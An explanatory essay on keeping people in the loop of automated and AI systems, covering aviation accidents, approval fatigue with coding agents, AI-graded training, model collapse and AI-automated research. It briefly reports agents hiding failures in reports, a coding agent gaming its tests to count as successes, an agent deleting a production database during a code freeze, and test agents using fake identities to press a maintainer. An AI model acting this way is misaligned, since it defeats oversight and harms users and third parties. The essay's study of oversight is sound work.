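The first officer sought an outside source by asking an air traffic controller for the aircraft's altitude, and the controller answered 900 feet. But the altitude on the controller's screen came from the aircraft's own transponder, so the answer only repeated the aircraft's own data. The first officer later asked for the speed. The radar system calculated this separately, from the aircraft's movement, but it gave speed over the ground, which differs from airspeed because of the wind. KNKT concluded that the crew could gain no additional data from these questions.

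The pilots could reverse MCAS's nose-down movement with switches on their control wheels, but MCAS started again if the sensor still gave a high reading five seconds later. It activated more than twenty times in the last six and a half minutes. The captain countered it repeatedly and then handed control to the first officer, whose corrections were too small. Pulling back on the column would normally have stopped the stabiliser from pushing the nose down, but Boeing had designed this safeguard not to work while MCAS was active. The remaining option was to cut power to the stabiliser's motor with a pair of switches.

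On the aircraft's previous flight, another crew with the same faulty sensor had used those switches and flown on to Jakarta, adjusting the stabiliser by hand. So a crew could intervene effectively without knowing about MCAS. But that captain's entry in the maintenance log mentioned neither the shaking column nor the switches, so the engineers in Jakarta worked from an incomplete summary. Their checks did not test the sensor's values. KNKT also criticises the accident crew's handling of the checklists and the aircraft, so the faulty sensor does not explain everything that went wrong.

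The second accident happened in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019. The Ethiopian investigators, quoted in AeroInside's *Ethiopian B38M near Bishoftu on Mar 10th 2019, impacted terrain after departure*, found that the most probable cause was repeated nose-down commands from MCAS, based on a false angle-of-attack reading. They listed reliance on a single sensor as a contributing factor. The US accident investigator, the NTSB, disputed other parts of their report. It found that an object, most likely a bird, had struck the sensor and broken off its vane. It also said that Boeing had sent information about MCAS to all operators of the aircraft four months before the crash. Secrecy about MCAS can therefore help explain the first accident, but it is a much weaker explanation for the second.

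After the Lion Air crash, Boeing brought forward a software update to make the disagreement alert work on every 737 MAX. In November 2020, the US Federal Aviation Administration also required new software that compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree. The alert gives pilots information they can act on. The comparison adds a second source of evidence to the loop without waiting for a pilot, which is further reason to think that an independent channel doesn't have to be a person.

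### Can a person take part in sensing at all?

Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* (2021) argues that nobody can interact meaningfully with data or sensors during collection. It defines the loop as including the sensors, the data, the model and the machinery that acts, and argues that no single person can understand all of it, let alone intervene. The essay contrasts today's systems, which decide in milliseconds, with Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who had 30 minutes in 1983 to judge whether a warning of nuclear attack was false.

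The objection holds while data is being collected. The bank's system records about 12 payments a second, and nobody on the Lion Air flight could have gone outside to inspect the sensor. But people had made the important decisions about sensing before take-off. Boeing's engineers chose to run MCAS from one sensor, Lion Air declined the optional indicator, and staff in Denpasar tested the replacement sensor. A person can govern choices like these, and can later check samples of the sensors' output. Carnegie Council itself recommends involving experts from different fields throughout a system's development and life, which is consistent with this.

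This reply creates a problem for the strong requirement, however. If a person approves the list of recorded details and audits a sample, the sensing loop still completes a cycle with every payment without a person in it. The human node is in a slower loop that determines how the fast one works. People in the slower loop can also make mistakes. Boeing discovered in 2017 that the disagreement alert was missing from many aircraft, judged that this did not affect safety, and scheduled the correction for 2020. According to KNKT, a Boeing review board reached the same judgement after the Lion Air crash.

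The workable arrangement for the bank is to name a manager who approves what the system records, orders the telephone audits and can add a missing detail. How well this protects customers depends partly on how often the manager checks. If the audits are weekly, a fault in what the system records can affect seven million payments before anyone could find it.

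## The deciding loop: approval before action

An approval step is the most familiar way to put a person in the deciding loop. Suppose a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs code over many steps to complete a task, proposes deleting a folder to free disk space. It shows the developer the command, perhaps with a line of explanation, and the developer judges whether the deletion is safe. The command then runs or is cancelled, and a log records the answer. The developer is a human node because the agent waits for their answer, which determines whether the folder is deleted. But a failure at any of these stages can turn the approval into a formality.

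### The proposal: how often to ask

People soon stop paying attention to an agent that asks about everything, but if it asks too rarely, they find its mistakes too late. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025), in *When Should Users Check?*, looked for a point between the two. They studied agents that carry out everyday computer tasks, such as booking a trip or turning scanned invoices into a spreadsheet. Most of these agents ran the whole task and let the user check only the result. Seven of the eight people in a preliminary study disliked this, but one said "I'd rather do it myself" about checking every step.

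Participants handled errors in a regular sequence. They checked whether the result was right, looked for the step where it had gone wrong, corrected that step, and had the agent redo everything after it. Suppose a task has 30 steps and the agent makes a mistake at step 3. If the user checks only at the end, the mistake spoils the 27 steps that follow. If the user checks after every ten steps, it spoils seven. Checking every step would prevent even that, but the user would have to answer 30 questions instead of three.

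Zhou and colleagues built a model that places checks to minimise the expected total time, and tested it on 48 people who each worked both with intermediate checks and with checking only at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. The comparison did not include approval of every step, so it does not show how much attention people lose when an agent asks constantly.

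The strong requirement leaves less room for such compromises. An agent completes a cycle of the deciding loop each time it runs a command, reads the result and chooses the next command. Read literally, the requirement therefore calls for a check at every step, the arrangement the participant would have given up on.

Saving time is also the wrong aim when a step cannot be undone. Li and colleagues argue that checks have to come before irreversible actions. They cite a coding agent from the company Replit that deleted a production database, the live data a business runs on, during a freeze on code changes. A check ten steps later would have come too late. An agent that asks before it deletes, pays or publishes, and otherwise works alone for a while, asks the user fewer questions but still asks the most important ones.

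### The evidence: what the reviewer sees

Next, the agent presents material for the reviewer to read. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) says this can include the agent's written reasoning, plans, choice of tools, messages to other programs, and output, all arriving faster than anyone can read. A summary is easier to read, but it may be wrong. The paper cites research in which agents gave reasons that had not driven their actions, or wrote reports that hid failures. It also cites a study of experienced developers who assumed that an agent would do what its plan said and that code was correct if it passed its tests.

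In the folder example, the agent might describe the command as "removes temporary files". If the agent is wrong about the folder's contents, the description will be wrong too, and a developer who relies on it will approve the deletion. A list of the folder's contents, taken directly from the operating system, would let the developer check the description. As with the sensing loop, the reviewer needs information from a source other than the system's own account.

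People are also more likely to agree with a system's answer if they see it before forming their own, an effect called anchoring bias. Most approval prompts show the system's answer first, displaying one recommended action and two buttons.

### The judgement: automation bias

Even a reviewer with good evidence may accept a machine's output and overlook the evidence against it, a tendency called automation bias. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) distinguishes two kinds of mistake that result. An omission error is a failure to act because the machine raised no alarm, as when a fraud analyst ignores an odd payment that the bank's system scored as safe. A commission error is following the machine's advice despite evidence against it, as when an analyst leaves a card blocked after the cardholder has confirmed the purchase.

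Green examined 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents that call for human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restrict decisions that a machine makes alone, 14 stress that officials keep their discretion, and seven require "meaningful" human involvement. An agency can satisfy the first kind of rule by having an official approve every output without checking it. The other two assume that officials can tell when the algorithm is wrong, and Green argues that most of the evidence contradicts this. For example, police in London judged matches from a live facial recognition system to be correct three times as often as they were.

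Officials who overrule an algorithm do not necessarily make better decisions. In several parts of the United States, judges often reject algorithms' recommendations to release defendants before trial, and so detain more people. Judges also often treat Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Green reports one encouraging exception: in an evaluation in Allegheny County, child-welfare staff overrode many of a screening tool's errors.

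### Do people and AI do better together?

The broadest evidence comes from *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which pooled the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments measured how well people and AI systems performed alone and together. In more than 95% of the human-AI systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, which is close to an approval step.

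The experiments used different measures, such as accuracy and quality ratings, so Vaccaro and colleagues converted each difference to Hedges' *g*. Apart from a correction for small samples, this is

*g* = (average score of the combination − average score of the comparison group) ÷ standard deviation of the scores

On average, the combinations did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74). If scores follow a bell curve, the average combination would beat about 74% of people working without help. But the combinations did worse than whichever of the two, person or AI, did better alone in the same experiment (*g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07). So, at least on what the experiments measured, adding AI usually improved on people alone, but using only the better of the two would have worked better.

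Much depended on which of them was better to begin with. Where people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (*g* = 0.46). Where the AI outperformed people, the combination did worse than the AI alone (*g* = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from a single set of experiments:

| Task | AI alone | People alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifying pictures of birds | 73% correct | 81% | 90% |
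| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% correct | 55% | 69% |

They suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust the AI. The people judging hotel reviews were barely better than chance, so they presumably could not tell which of the AI's answers to reject.

Another reason the same reviewer can help one system and harm another is that a more accurate system has fewer errors to catch and more correct answers to overturn by mistake. Suppose a reviewer catches half of a system's errors but also wrongly overturns 4% of its correct answers. If the system makes 100 errors in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, the reviewer leaves 50 of them in place and adds 36, which reduces the total to 86. If an improved system makes only 20 errors, the same reviewer leaves 10 and adds about 39, which raises the total to about 49.

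The strong requirement adds people to systems that could run without them, so the fair comparison is with the AI alone. Where the AI is better than people alone, the evidence suggests that adding people makes the results worse on average. For a government that would otherwise leave a decision to unaided officials, the relevant comparison is with people alone, which is much more favourable to combining the two.

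The severity of errors matters as well as average accuracy. Refusing a harmless command delays the agent by a minute, but approving the deletion of a database may destroy a company's records. A reviewer who makes more mistakes than they prevent can still be worth having if the mistakes they prevent are far more harmful. The experiments were not designed to weigh errors by severity, and they did not measure the value of having someone to answer for the result. They also varied so widely that the average is a poor guide to any particular system.

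Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated the analysis with experiments on generative AI, which produces text, images or code, and found the same pattern in an almost entirely new set of studies. Across 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers, people working with AI did better than people working alone (*g* = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also tested the AI alone, the combination did worse than the better of the person alone and the AI alone (*g* = −0.35). AI agents found the papers and extracted the numbers, and the researchers checked only 30 papers at each stage, so individual figures may contain errors.

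The two analyses differ on explanations. In the earlier one, neither explaining the AI's output nor showing how confident the AI was made a significant difference. In the later one, people who received explanations gained more from the AI. It also found better results when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, while the earlier analysis had only three such experiments, too few for a clear result. This doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement, but the idea makes sense for the bank. An analyst can add information the system doesn't have by phoning the cardholder, but may only add errors by guessing again from the same payment details.

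### The action: when approval is switched off

An approval step protects people only if the system waits for the approval before acting. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, approve 97% of its requests for permission but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. The 97% figure alone does little to show whether users review carefully, because most commands are probably safe and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them too. But users evidently do push back on some plans, and a plan may be easier to judge than a single command in the middle of a job.

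Many users also remove the approval step. A quarter of interactive sessions start with permission checks off, and 62% of users have turned the checks off at some point or told the agent not to ask again about commands it runs on their computer. According to The Decoder, other figures from Anthropic show that new users let the agent run without approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to more than 40% after roughly 750 sessions. Experienced users interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of work steps compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic sees this as a change of strategy, from approving each step (in the loop) to stepping in when something goes wrong (on the loop).

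Anthropic tested how well people review commands by hiring 1,053 people for a coding study. In each session, the text of one permission request changed to a clearly dangerous command, though approving it would not run anything dangerous. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what for. Only 143, or 13.6%, refused the command. Testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session, and about 5% once they had seen 50 or more requests.

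An automated checker, which Anthropic calls auto mode, blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It let through only six that the testers had refused. Requiring both to approve each command would have blocked 943, or 89.6%, so adding the person to the automated checker would have gained almost nothing in this test.

One reason to treat the figures with caution is that Anthropic sells the agent and had an interest in showing that fewer interruptions are safe. Another is that the testers worked in a test environment with none of their own projects at risk, so they may have cared less than a developer would at work. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for in 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users chose their own settings and a model graded the sessions,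 so other differences between the two groups could explain part of the gap.

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans. The agent goes back to asking the user after the automated checker blocks three actions in a row or twenty in one session, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems. For most commands, though, the deciding loop now has no person in it. The strong requirement would forbid this even if the automated checker is the better reviewer.

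### The record: who approved, and what they knew

The log shows that someone approved the action. The entry looks the same whether the developer studied the command for five minutes or approved it immediately, so it is weak evidence that anyone exercised judgement. A more useful record would include what the reviewer saw, how long they took, any reason they gave, and what happened afterwards.

Mitchell and colleagues suggest looking for patterns in such records. If reviews get shorter while the approval rate stays the same, or take no longer when the agent's work becomes more complicated, the reviewer's attention may be fading. They warn that this is a form of workplace surveillance, and that an employer could use the data to judge staff performance instead. Reviewers may also change their behavior to look attentive. Someone who knows that quick approvals look bad can leave the prompt open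 for a minute without reading it.

The record can also lead people to blame the wrong person. Green argues that oversight policies let agencies and software vendors shift responsibility for an algorithm's harms onto the lower-level staff who operate it, and give everyone else a false sense of security. An official whose name is on every decision may have had no say in whether the agency bought the algorithm.

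Green instead proposes what he calls institutional oversight. An agency would first have to justify in writing why it should use an algorithm at all, and show evidence that its staff can oversee it as planned. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. If there is no good evidence that the oversight works, Green would keep the algorithm out of the decision. The bank could borrow the first part by testing its analysts on payments with known answers before it relies on them to catch mistakes.

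Approvals may also affect how the system behaves later. Developers train many AI models on human feedback and often judge agents by whether users accept their work. Mitchell and colleagues worry that if tired reviewers approve plans because they are short and confident, training will favour such plans, which are harder to scrutinise. They present this as a possible feedback loop and do not measure how often it occurs.

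### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The testers' results show what can happen within a single session. Lisanne Bainbridge, a cognitive psychologist, identified a problem that develops more slowly in her 1983 paper "Ironies of Automation". Designers automate the parts of a job they know how to automate and leave the rest to the operator. The operator spends most of the time monitoring, gets little practice, and has to take over when something unusual happens. This operator needs more training than someone who does the whole job by hand.

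The first operators of an automated plant may cope well because they used to run it manually. Bainbridge, quoted in *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026), noted a concern that automated systems were "riding on their skills, which later generations of operators cannot be expected to have". A bank that replaced its fraud investigators with people who had only approved or rejected scores would have the same problem, and might not notice it until the system failed.

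Mitchell and colleagues apply this argument to AI agents and conclude that "oversight degrades the overseer": current agents weaken the human abilities that their safety depends on. An agent's user has to pursue their own goal, follow what the agent is doing, and judge whether each step is safe. Good oversight needs slow, deliberate thought, but the repeated prompts encourage quick, habitual answers. The agent also does the work that would have kept the user's skills fresh.

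The evidence for the short-term part of this claim is fairly strong, and the testers' falling catch rate supports it. The long-term part is less certain. Much of the research that Mitchell and colleagues cite is about people who use AI to do a task, such as writing an essay, rather than people who supervise it. Other evidence comes from developers' own accounts of losing concentration. It is reasonable to expect that a developer who stops writing code will get worse at reviewing it, but none of these studies tested this by following reviewers of AI agents for years.

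### Remedies for approval fatigue

Mitchell and colleagues propose six groups of remedies, some for the companies that build agents and others for the organisations that use them.

| Remedy | Examples | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | The reviewer writes down their own view before seeing the agent's, or answers a question such as what evidence would change their mind | Less anchoring and more deliberate thought |
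| Decision design | Limits on what the agent may do without approval; review of related actions in one batch; automatic checks where no judgement is needed | Attention saved for decisions that need it |
| Behavioural monitoring | Planted errors, records of review times, and later audits of past decisions | Early signs that review is failing |
| Training and exercises | Regular work without AI, and practice in spotting the errors that AI typically makes | Skills that would otherwise fade |
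| Workload and scheduling | Enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts | Less fatigue |
| Role design | Reviewers who know the subject and don't benefit from approving, with no targets for output | Fewer reasons to say yes by default |

Several of these remedies work even if the reviewer doesn't realise that their attention is slipping. If the reviewer misses a planted error, for example, the organisation can see the problem and respond with a break or retraining. Anthropic's study used the same method on its testers. But most of the remedies come from research on other kinds of automation, and Mitchell and colleagues do not test whether the full set improves oversight of agents. They also concede that users may dislike systems designed to prevent overreliance on AI.

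Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. The first is that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives users results to evaluate, while an agent asks users to authorise actions as a plan unfolds. The second is that better explanations and logs will be enough. They partly agree, but point out that explanations can make people trust a system too much, and that no screen design will keep someone alert after hours of approvals. The third is that future AI will be reliable enough to need no oversight. They think this has not been shown, and add that a system trained on the approvals of inattentive people could become harder to oversee.

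Of the remedies, decision design fits the strong requirement least well. It protects the reviewer's attention by letting the agent take routine actions alone, so part of the deciding loop runs without a person. An organisation that required approval for every action would need the other five groups of remedies to keep approvals from becoming automatic, and enough staff to share the work.

### When a maintainer said no

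Human review sometimes stops a harmful action. In July 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) was running exercises to measure the cyber abilities of advanced AI models. It had given the AI agents internet access and switched off filters that the models' developers use to prevent misuse. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations in 10 of the 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent proposed a harmful change to a public software project and used fake identities to press a maintainer, one of the people who decide which changes go into the project, to accept it. The maintainer recognised the problem and refused.

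The maintainer's position differed from that of a developer clicking through an agent's prompts. The change could not enter the project until someone accepted it, so doing nothing kept it out. The maintainer was also reviewing a stranger's proposal, and had no task of their own that approval would speed up. Mitchell and colleagues recommend a similar separation between the reviewer and anyone who benefits from the approval. A single case can't show which of these differences mattered, or how many maintainers would have done the same.

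AISI warns against taking too much comfort from the outcome. It found that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance, with no technical barrier that would reliably stop a more capable agent. Its own staff were not watching the agents work. They learned of the problem when a general security monitor flagged unusual data leaving a test system, and they stopped all the runs within an hour. AISI has since begun to tighten limits on internet access and to add monitoring that can block an agent's actions during a run.

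## The learning and adaptation loops: approval of changes to the system

Approval of a change to the system itself covers everything the system does until the next change, while a developer's approval of a command covers only that command. At the bank, one approval of a retrained model covers a week of scores, and each hourly threshold applies to about 42,000 payments. A person in these loops makes far fewer decisions, but has to judge behaviour that has not happened yet.

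In training, a person can take part at four points:

- choosing the data the model learns from
- setting the objective, the quantity that training tries to raise or lower
- grading the model's outputs, so that training can favour the better ones
- approving the release of the finished model

Developers of large language models have handed part of each job to machines. Grading shows most clearly how this happened.

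### From human grades to machine grades

A language model first learns to predict text, which does not by itself make it helpful. To train a model to follow instructions, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI had about 40 contractors rank several answers to the same prompt, as they describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). They then trained a second model, called a reward model, to predict the rankings. It gives each answer a score *r*, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer A to answer B is

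*P* = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−(*r*_A − *r*_B)))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 2 gives about 88%. The language model was then trained on about 31,000 prompts, with the reward model grading its answers without any human labels. So even in this method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback, people work in the slow loop that builds the reward model, and the fast loop runs without them. The contractors aren't accountable for the result either, just as a cardholder who disputes a payment isn't accountable for the bank's next model.

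In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic wrote a short list of principles and had a model criticise and rewrite its own answers to fit them. A model also compared pairs of answers for harmlessness, and its choices replaced the contractors' rankings. People still rated helpfulness, but for harmlessness their work moved from grading answers to writing the standard and checking the results.

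Grades from a model can work about as well as grades from people, at least on average. In *RLAIF* (2023), Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google trained one summarising model on AI feedback and another on human feedback. Human judges preferred the first to a baseline trained on neither 71% of the time and the second 73% of the time, too small a difference to show that either was better. But an average can hide a consistent error. If one AI grader always overlooks the same kind of mistake, the new model learns to overlook it too, whereas 40 contractors will probably not all miss it.

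For mathematics and programming, developers can often do without opinions, because a program can compare an answer with the known solution or run the code against tests. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, reported in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) that training with simple rules of this kind raised a model's score on a mathematics competition from 15.6% to 71.0%. The known solution gives this grader reference information that the model's own record lacks.

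A model can still learn to satisfy the grader without doing the task. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, describes a coding agent that learned during training that it could end a program early, before all the tests ran, and have the attempt count as a success. A person who saw only the rising score would have had no reason to object. The researchers used another model to read the agent's written reasoning and find such tricks.

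### Data, objectives and release

Models also write training data. In *Self-Instruct* (2022), Wang, Kordi and colleagues started with 175 seed tasks written by people and had a language model produce about 52,000 more instructions, with examples. When one researcher checked 200 of them, 92% described a valid task, but only 54% had a valid instruction, input and output. Training on this data still made the model much better at following instructions. People chose the seed tasks and checked a sample, which was enough to estimate the error rate but not to correct the roughly 51,800 instructions they hadn't checked.

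A model that selects its own training data could make an error permanent. A commenter on *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* imagines a chatbot that researches the facts in its own answers, then trains on the findings and discards any text that contradicts them. If a finding is wrong, the chatbot will discard the evidence that would correct it. Someone who approves only the finished model would not see the discarded text.

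The objective is smaller than the data, and a person can examine it directly. Suppose the bank's training process counts a wrongly blocked customer as one-tenth as bad as a missed theft. Raising that figure to one-fifth would make the next model more lenient everywhere, which no analyst could achieve by correcting labels one at a time. Chin and colleagues define control as the ability to set attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to reset goals later. By that standard, a manager who chose the figure years ago and can no longer change it has lost some control, however well the model performs.

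A model given the right objective may still learn a different one. Li and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents could still navigate a changed environment but pursued something that had only coincided with the reward in training. They also cite models that did equally well on validation data, the examples held back to test a model, but behaved differently in tests that imitated real use. The person who approves a release therefore needs results from conditions the training data did not cover. For the bank, that might mean testing on a holiday weekend or a new kind of theft, because two very different models can look the same on last week's payments alone.

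### Model collapse

As models write more of the data that later models learn from, the learning loop can lose its connection to anything outside it. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (2024), Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues tested this by training a small language model on Wikipedia articles, having it generate a replacement data set, training the next model on that, and repeating the process. Given a prompt about medieval church architecture, the ninth-generation model produced a list of jackrabbits with different-coloured tails.

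The researchers call this process model collapse. Rare cases disappear first, and later generations lose most of their variety. For example, suppose someone fits a bell curve to the heights of 100 people, draws 100 new heights from the curve, fits another curve to those, and continues. With the standard maximum-likelihood formula, the expected variance shrinks to 99/100 of its previous value each time. After 100 generations it is about 37% of the original, and very tall and very short people have almost vanished from the data. This happens without a mistake at any step, because each sample misses some of the extremes and the next curve is fitted only to that sample.

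However, replacing all the data every time is an unusually harsh test. When Shumailov and colleagues kept 10% of the original data in each generation, the decline was much smaller. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024), Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues proved that for linear regression, a simple statistical model, error grows in proportion to the number of generations if new data replace the old, so after ten generations it is ten times its first value. If developers instead add the generated data to everything they already have, the error never exceeds π²/6, or about 1.64, times its first value. Experiments with small language models and image models showed the same contrast.

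Li and colleagues report that performance can decline even when data accumulates, if a developer with a fixed computing budget trains on only a sample of the growing collection. They also cite regression results in which a mismatch between real and generated data leaves an error that never falls to zero. A developer therefore has to decide which original data to keep and how much fresh data to add. Real data prevented collapse in these experiments, none of which had a person in the loop. This matches the result for sensing, where a loop needed outside information but not necessarily from a person.

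The bank could cause a similar problem if it treated every blocked payment as a confirmed theft. It blocks 35,000 payments a week. If 30% of those are honest purchases, as in the earlier telephone audit example, the new model learns from 10,500 honest payments labelled as fraud. It will tend to block more payments like them, which adds more false labels the following week. The audit's 200 calls a day give the bank up to 1,400 checked labels a week, about 4% of the blocks. A manager can require the bank to train only on those labels and on real disputes.

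### AI systems that do AI research

At an AI company, the learning loop extends beyond a single training run. Researchers choose what to try, write the code, run experiments and use the results to design the next model, and AI agents now do much of this work. *When AI Builds AI*, from a July 2025 workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), describes two views of the trend. Some observers expect fully automated AI research and development (R&D), with rapid progress that people struggle to understand and control. Others see the trend as an ordinary extension of existing software tools.

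Two companies published measures of their own progress in September 2026. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced an index of how much of the company's AI R&D its model Claude performs. The index uses a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI, from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy). According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude "leads" 26% of the work as of August, up from less than 1% in February. "Leads" means AL4, where the AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt and a person supervises. At AL3, the AI does large portions of the work under close human direction. More than 90% of the work is at AL3 or above, and none is at AL5.

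OpenAI, in *Research acceleration* (2026), said that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern".

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | Claude "leads" 26% of AI R&D work | The company has an "automated research intern" |
| What the AI does | Most of a task, from a high-level prompt | Well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days |
| What people do | Set the task and supervise | Direct the work and set research priorities |
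| Who measured it | Anthropic, using its own models to rate the work | OpenAI |

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a narrowing role for people in engineering, where they still set the goal but no longer choose the method. In the terms used for other loops, a person who sets a task and then supervises the AI's work on it has moved from "in the loop" to "on the loop" for that work.

Anthropic's own figures show that people review very little of its agents' work. Mint reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on the company's most-used internal platform in August. An automated monitor checks every action before it runs. That month it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or roughly 21,000. Another system examines work afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and people receive about 50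 of the most urgent. This may be a sensible use of their attention, but a machine decides whether each action goes ahead.

People can also become the slowest part of the process. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review had become the constraint at Anthropic as Claude wrote more of the code. This follows Amdahl's law: the part of a process that isn't sped up limits the gain from speeding up the rest. If review takes 20% of a project's time and everything else becomes ten times faster, the whole project becomes only about 3.6 times faster. Review then takes over 70% of the project's time, so a company in a hurry has a strong reason to shorten it.

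The companies reported all these figures themselves, and each chose its own milestone, judged its own work and sells the systems concerned. Outside evaluators have begun to check some of the claims. METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, had extensive access to Anthropic's internal data for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The newsletter post *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's central estimate that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. METR could publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot fully check the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence, saying that it wanted to avoid helping other developers.

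METR also disagreed in part with Anthropic's account of its own position. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risks from the mid-July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. A threshold works as a gate only if someone reliably notices when the system reaches it, and here two groups with much of the same data differed on whether it had been reached.

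There is even less evidence about oversight than about speed. *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, a summary of a paper that proposes 14 metrics for AI companies to track, notes that little data exists on how automating research affects people's ability to oversee it. The share of work that Claude leads measures who does the work. To meet the strong requirement, the company would also have to show which named person could have refused each new model's data, objective or release, and what that person knew at the time.

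### Changes without retraining

Four kinds of change are common in the adaptation loop:

- Memory. A coding agent saves a note that the tests in one folder are broken, and skips them in later sessions. If the note is wrong, the mistake lasts until someone deletes it.
- Instructions. Many agents read a file of standing instructions at the start of each job, and some can edit that file.
- Thresholds. The bank's system scores payments exactly as before but blocks more of them after it lowers its threshold.
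- Tools. An agent writes a script and uses it in later jobs, or connects to a new service that lets it send messages or spend money.

Each of these can make an earlier release approval out of date. A safety test of a model that could only read files is weak evidence about the same model after someone has given it a tool for deleting them. In the discussion below *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI*, its author suggested limiting such changes by minimising the feedback that a system may respond to. A commenter objected that this gains safety by giving up usefulness. For example, an agent that keeps no notes between sessions needs no one to approve them, but its user has to explain the project again each session.

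These changes are in one respect easier to supervise than training. A new memory or instruction is usually a few lines of text, so a developer can read the old and new versions side by side, which nobody can usefully do with billions of parameters. The text can still mislead, since "skip the broken tests" looks harmless to a reviewer who doesn't know whether the tests are broken. But the system can keep the change in draft until a person accepts it, with little disruption because the old version stays in use.

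Speed is the harder problem because some systems have to adapt within seconds. An aircraft accident in 1967 shows what can go wrong when such a system adapts incorrectly.

### The X-15 accident

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that flew from the dense lower atmosphere to the edge of space. Its flight controller's gain determined how far the controls moved in response to a given unwanted rotation. In thin air the tail surfaces have little effect, so the gain has to be high. In dense air the same gain moves them too far, so the aircraft overshoots and the next correction is too large in the other direction.

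One of the three X-15s had a self-adjusting controller, the Honeywell MH-96. It kept the gain as high as it could, and reduced it when it detected the small oscillations that indicate too much gain. This adaptation loop ran throughout the flight without a pilot's approval, and the aircraft had used it on all 64 earlier flights.

On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the aircraft to 266,000 feet. Richard Hallion's NASA history *On the Frontier* (1984) describes the flight. An electrical disturbance during the climb distracted Adams and degraded the controls. The aircraft then drifted off its heading until it was flying sideways. Engineers on the ground had no display of its heading, and told Adams he was in good shape shortly before he reported a spin. The spin began at about 230,000 feet, at five times the speed of sound.

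Adams came out of the spin at 118,000 feet, upside down in a steep dive, with enough height left to recover. The MH-96 then began to oscillate in a way that stopped it from lowering its gain. As the air grew denser, the aircraft pitched up and down more and more violently. It broke apart at around 65,000 feet, and Adams died.

The joint NASA and Air Force accident board attributed the loss of heading to distraction, a misread instrument and possibly vertigo. It found that the adaptive controller then caused the aircraft to break up. It recommended adding a heading display to the control room and medically screening pilots for vertigo. So the controller was not the only cause, and a better view of the heading might have prevented the spin.

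The accident is poor evidence for an approval step. Adams had seconds to act and was already trying to recover from an inverted dive, so asking him to confirm each gain would have added to his work. The fault was in a mechanism for lowering the gain that depended on the same oscillations it was supposed to control, and protection against this had to be in place before take-off.

### Approving a range of changes in advance

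Engineers can provide that protection by deciding beforehand how far a controller may adapt. In gain scheduling, they work out suitable gains for each combination of speed and altitude and store them in a table. If a controller still has to learn during operation, they can set upper and lower limits on what it may change. A commenter on *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* points out that factories have used neural networks in adaptive process control since the mid-1990s. Their engineers limit the size, rate and direction of each adjustment. A person approves these limits once, and the controller can then make any number of changes within them.

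Medical regulators have turned the same idea into a procedure. A manufacturer in the United States would normally need new permission from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for a significant change to a device, which is awkward for software that improves by retraining. Since December 2022, a federal law has let the FDA approve a predetermined change control plan along with the device. The agency's guidance of December 2024 asks for a plan in three parts:

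1. A description of each planned change.
2. A protocol for making it, including how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, test it against set pass marks and issue the update.
3. An assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the changes affect one another.

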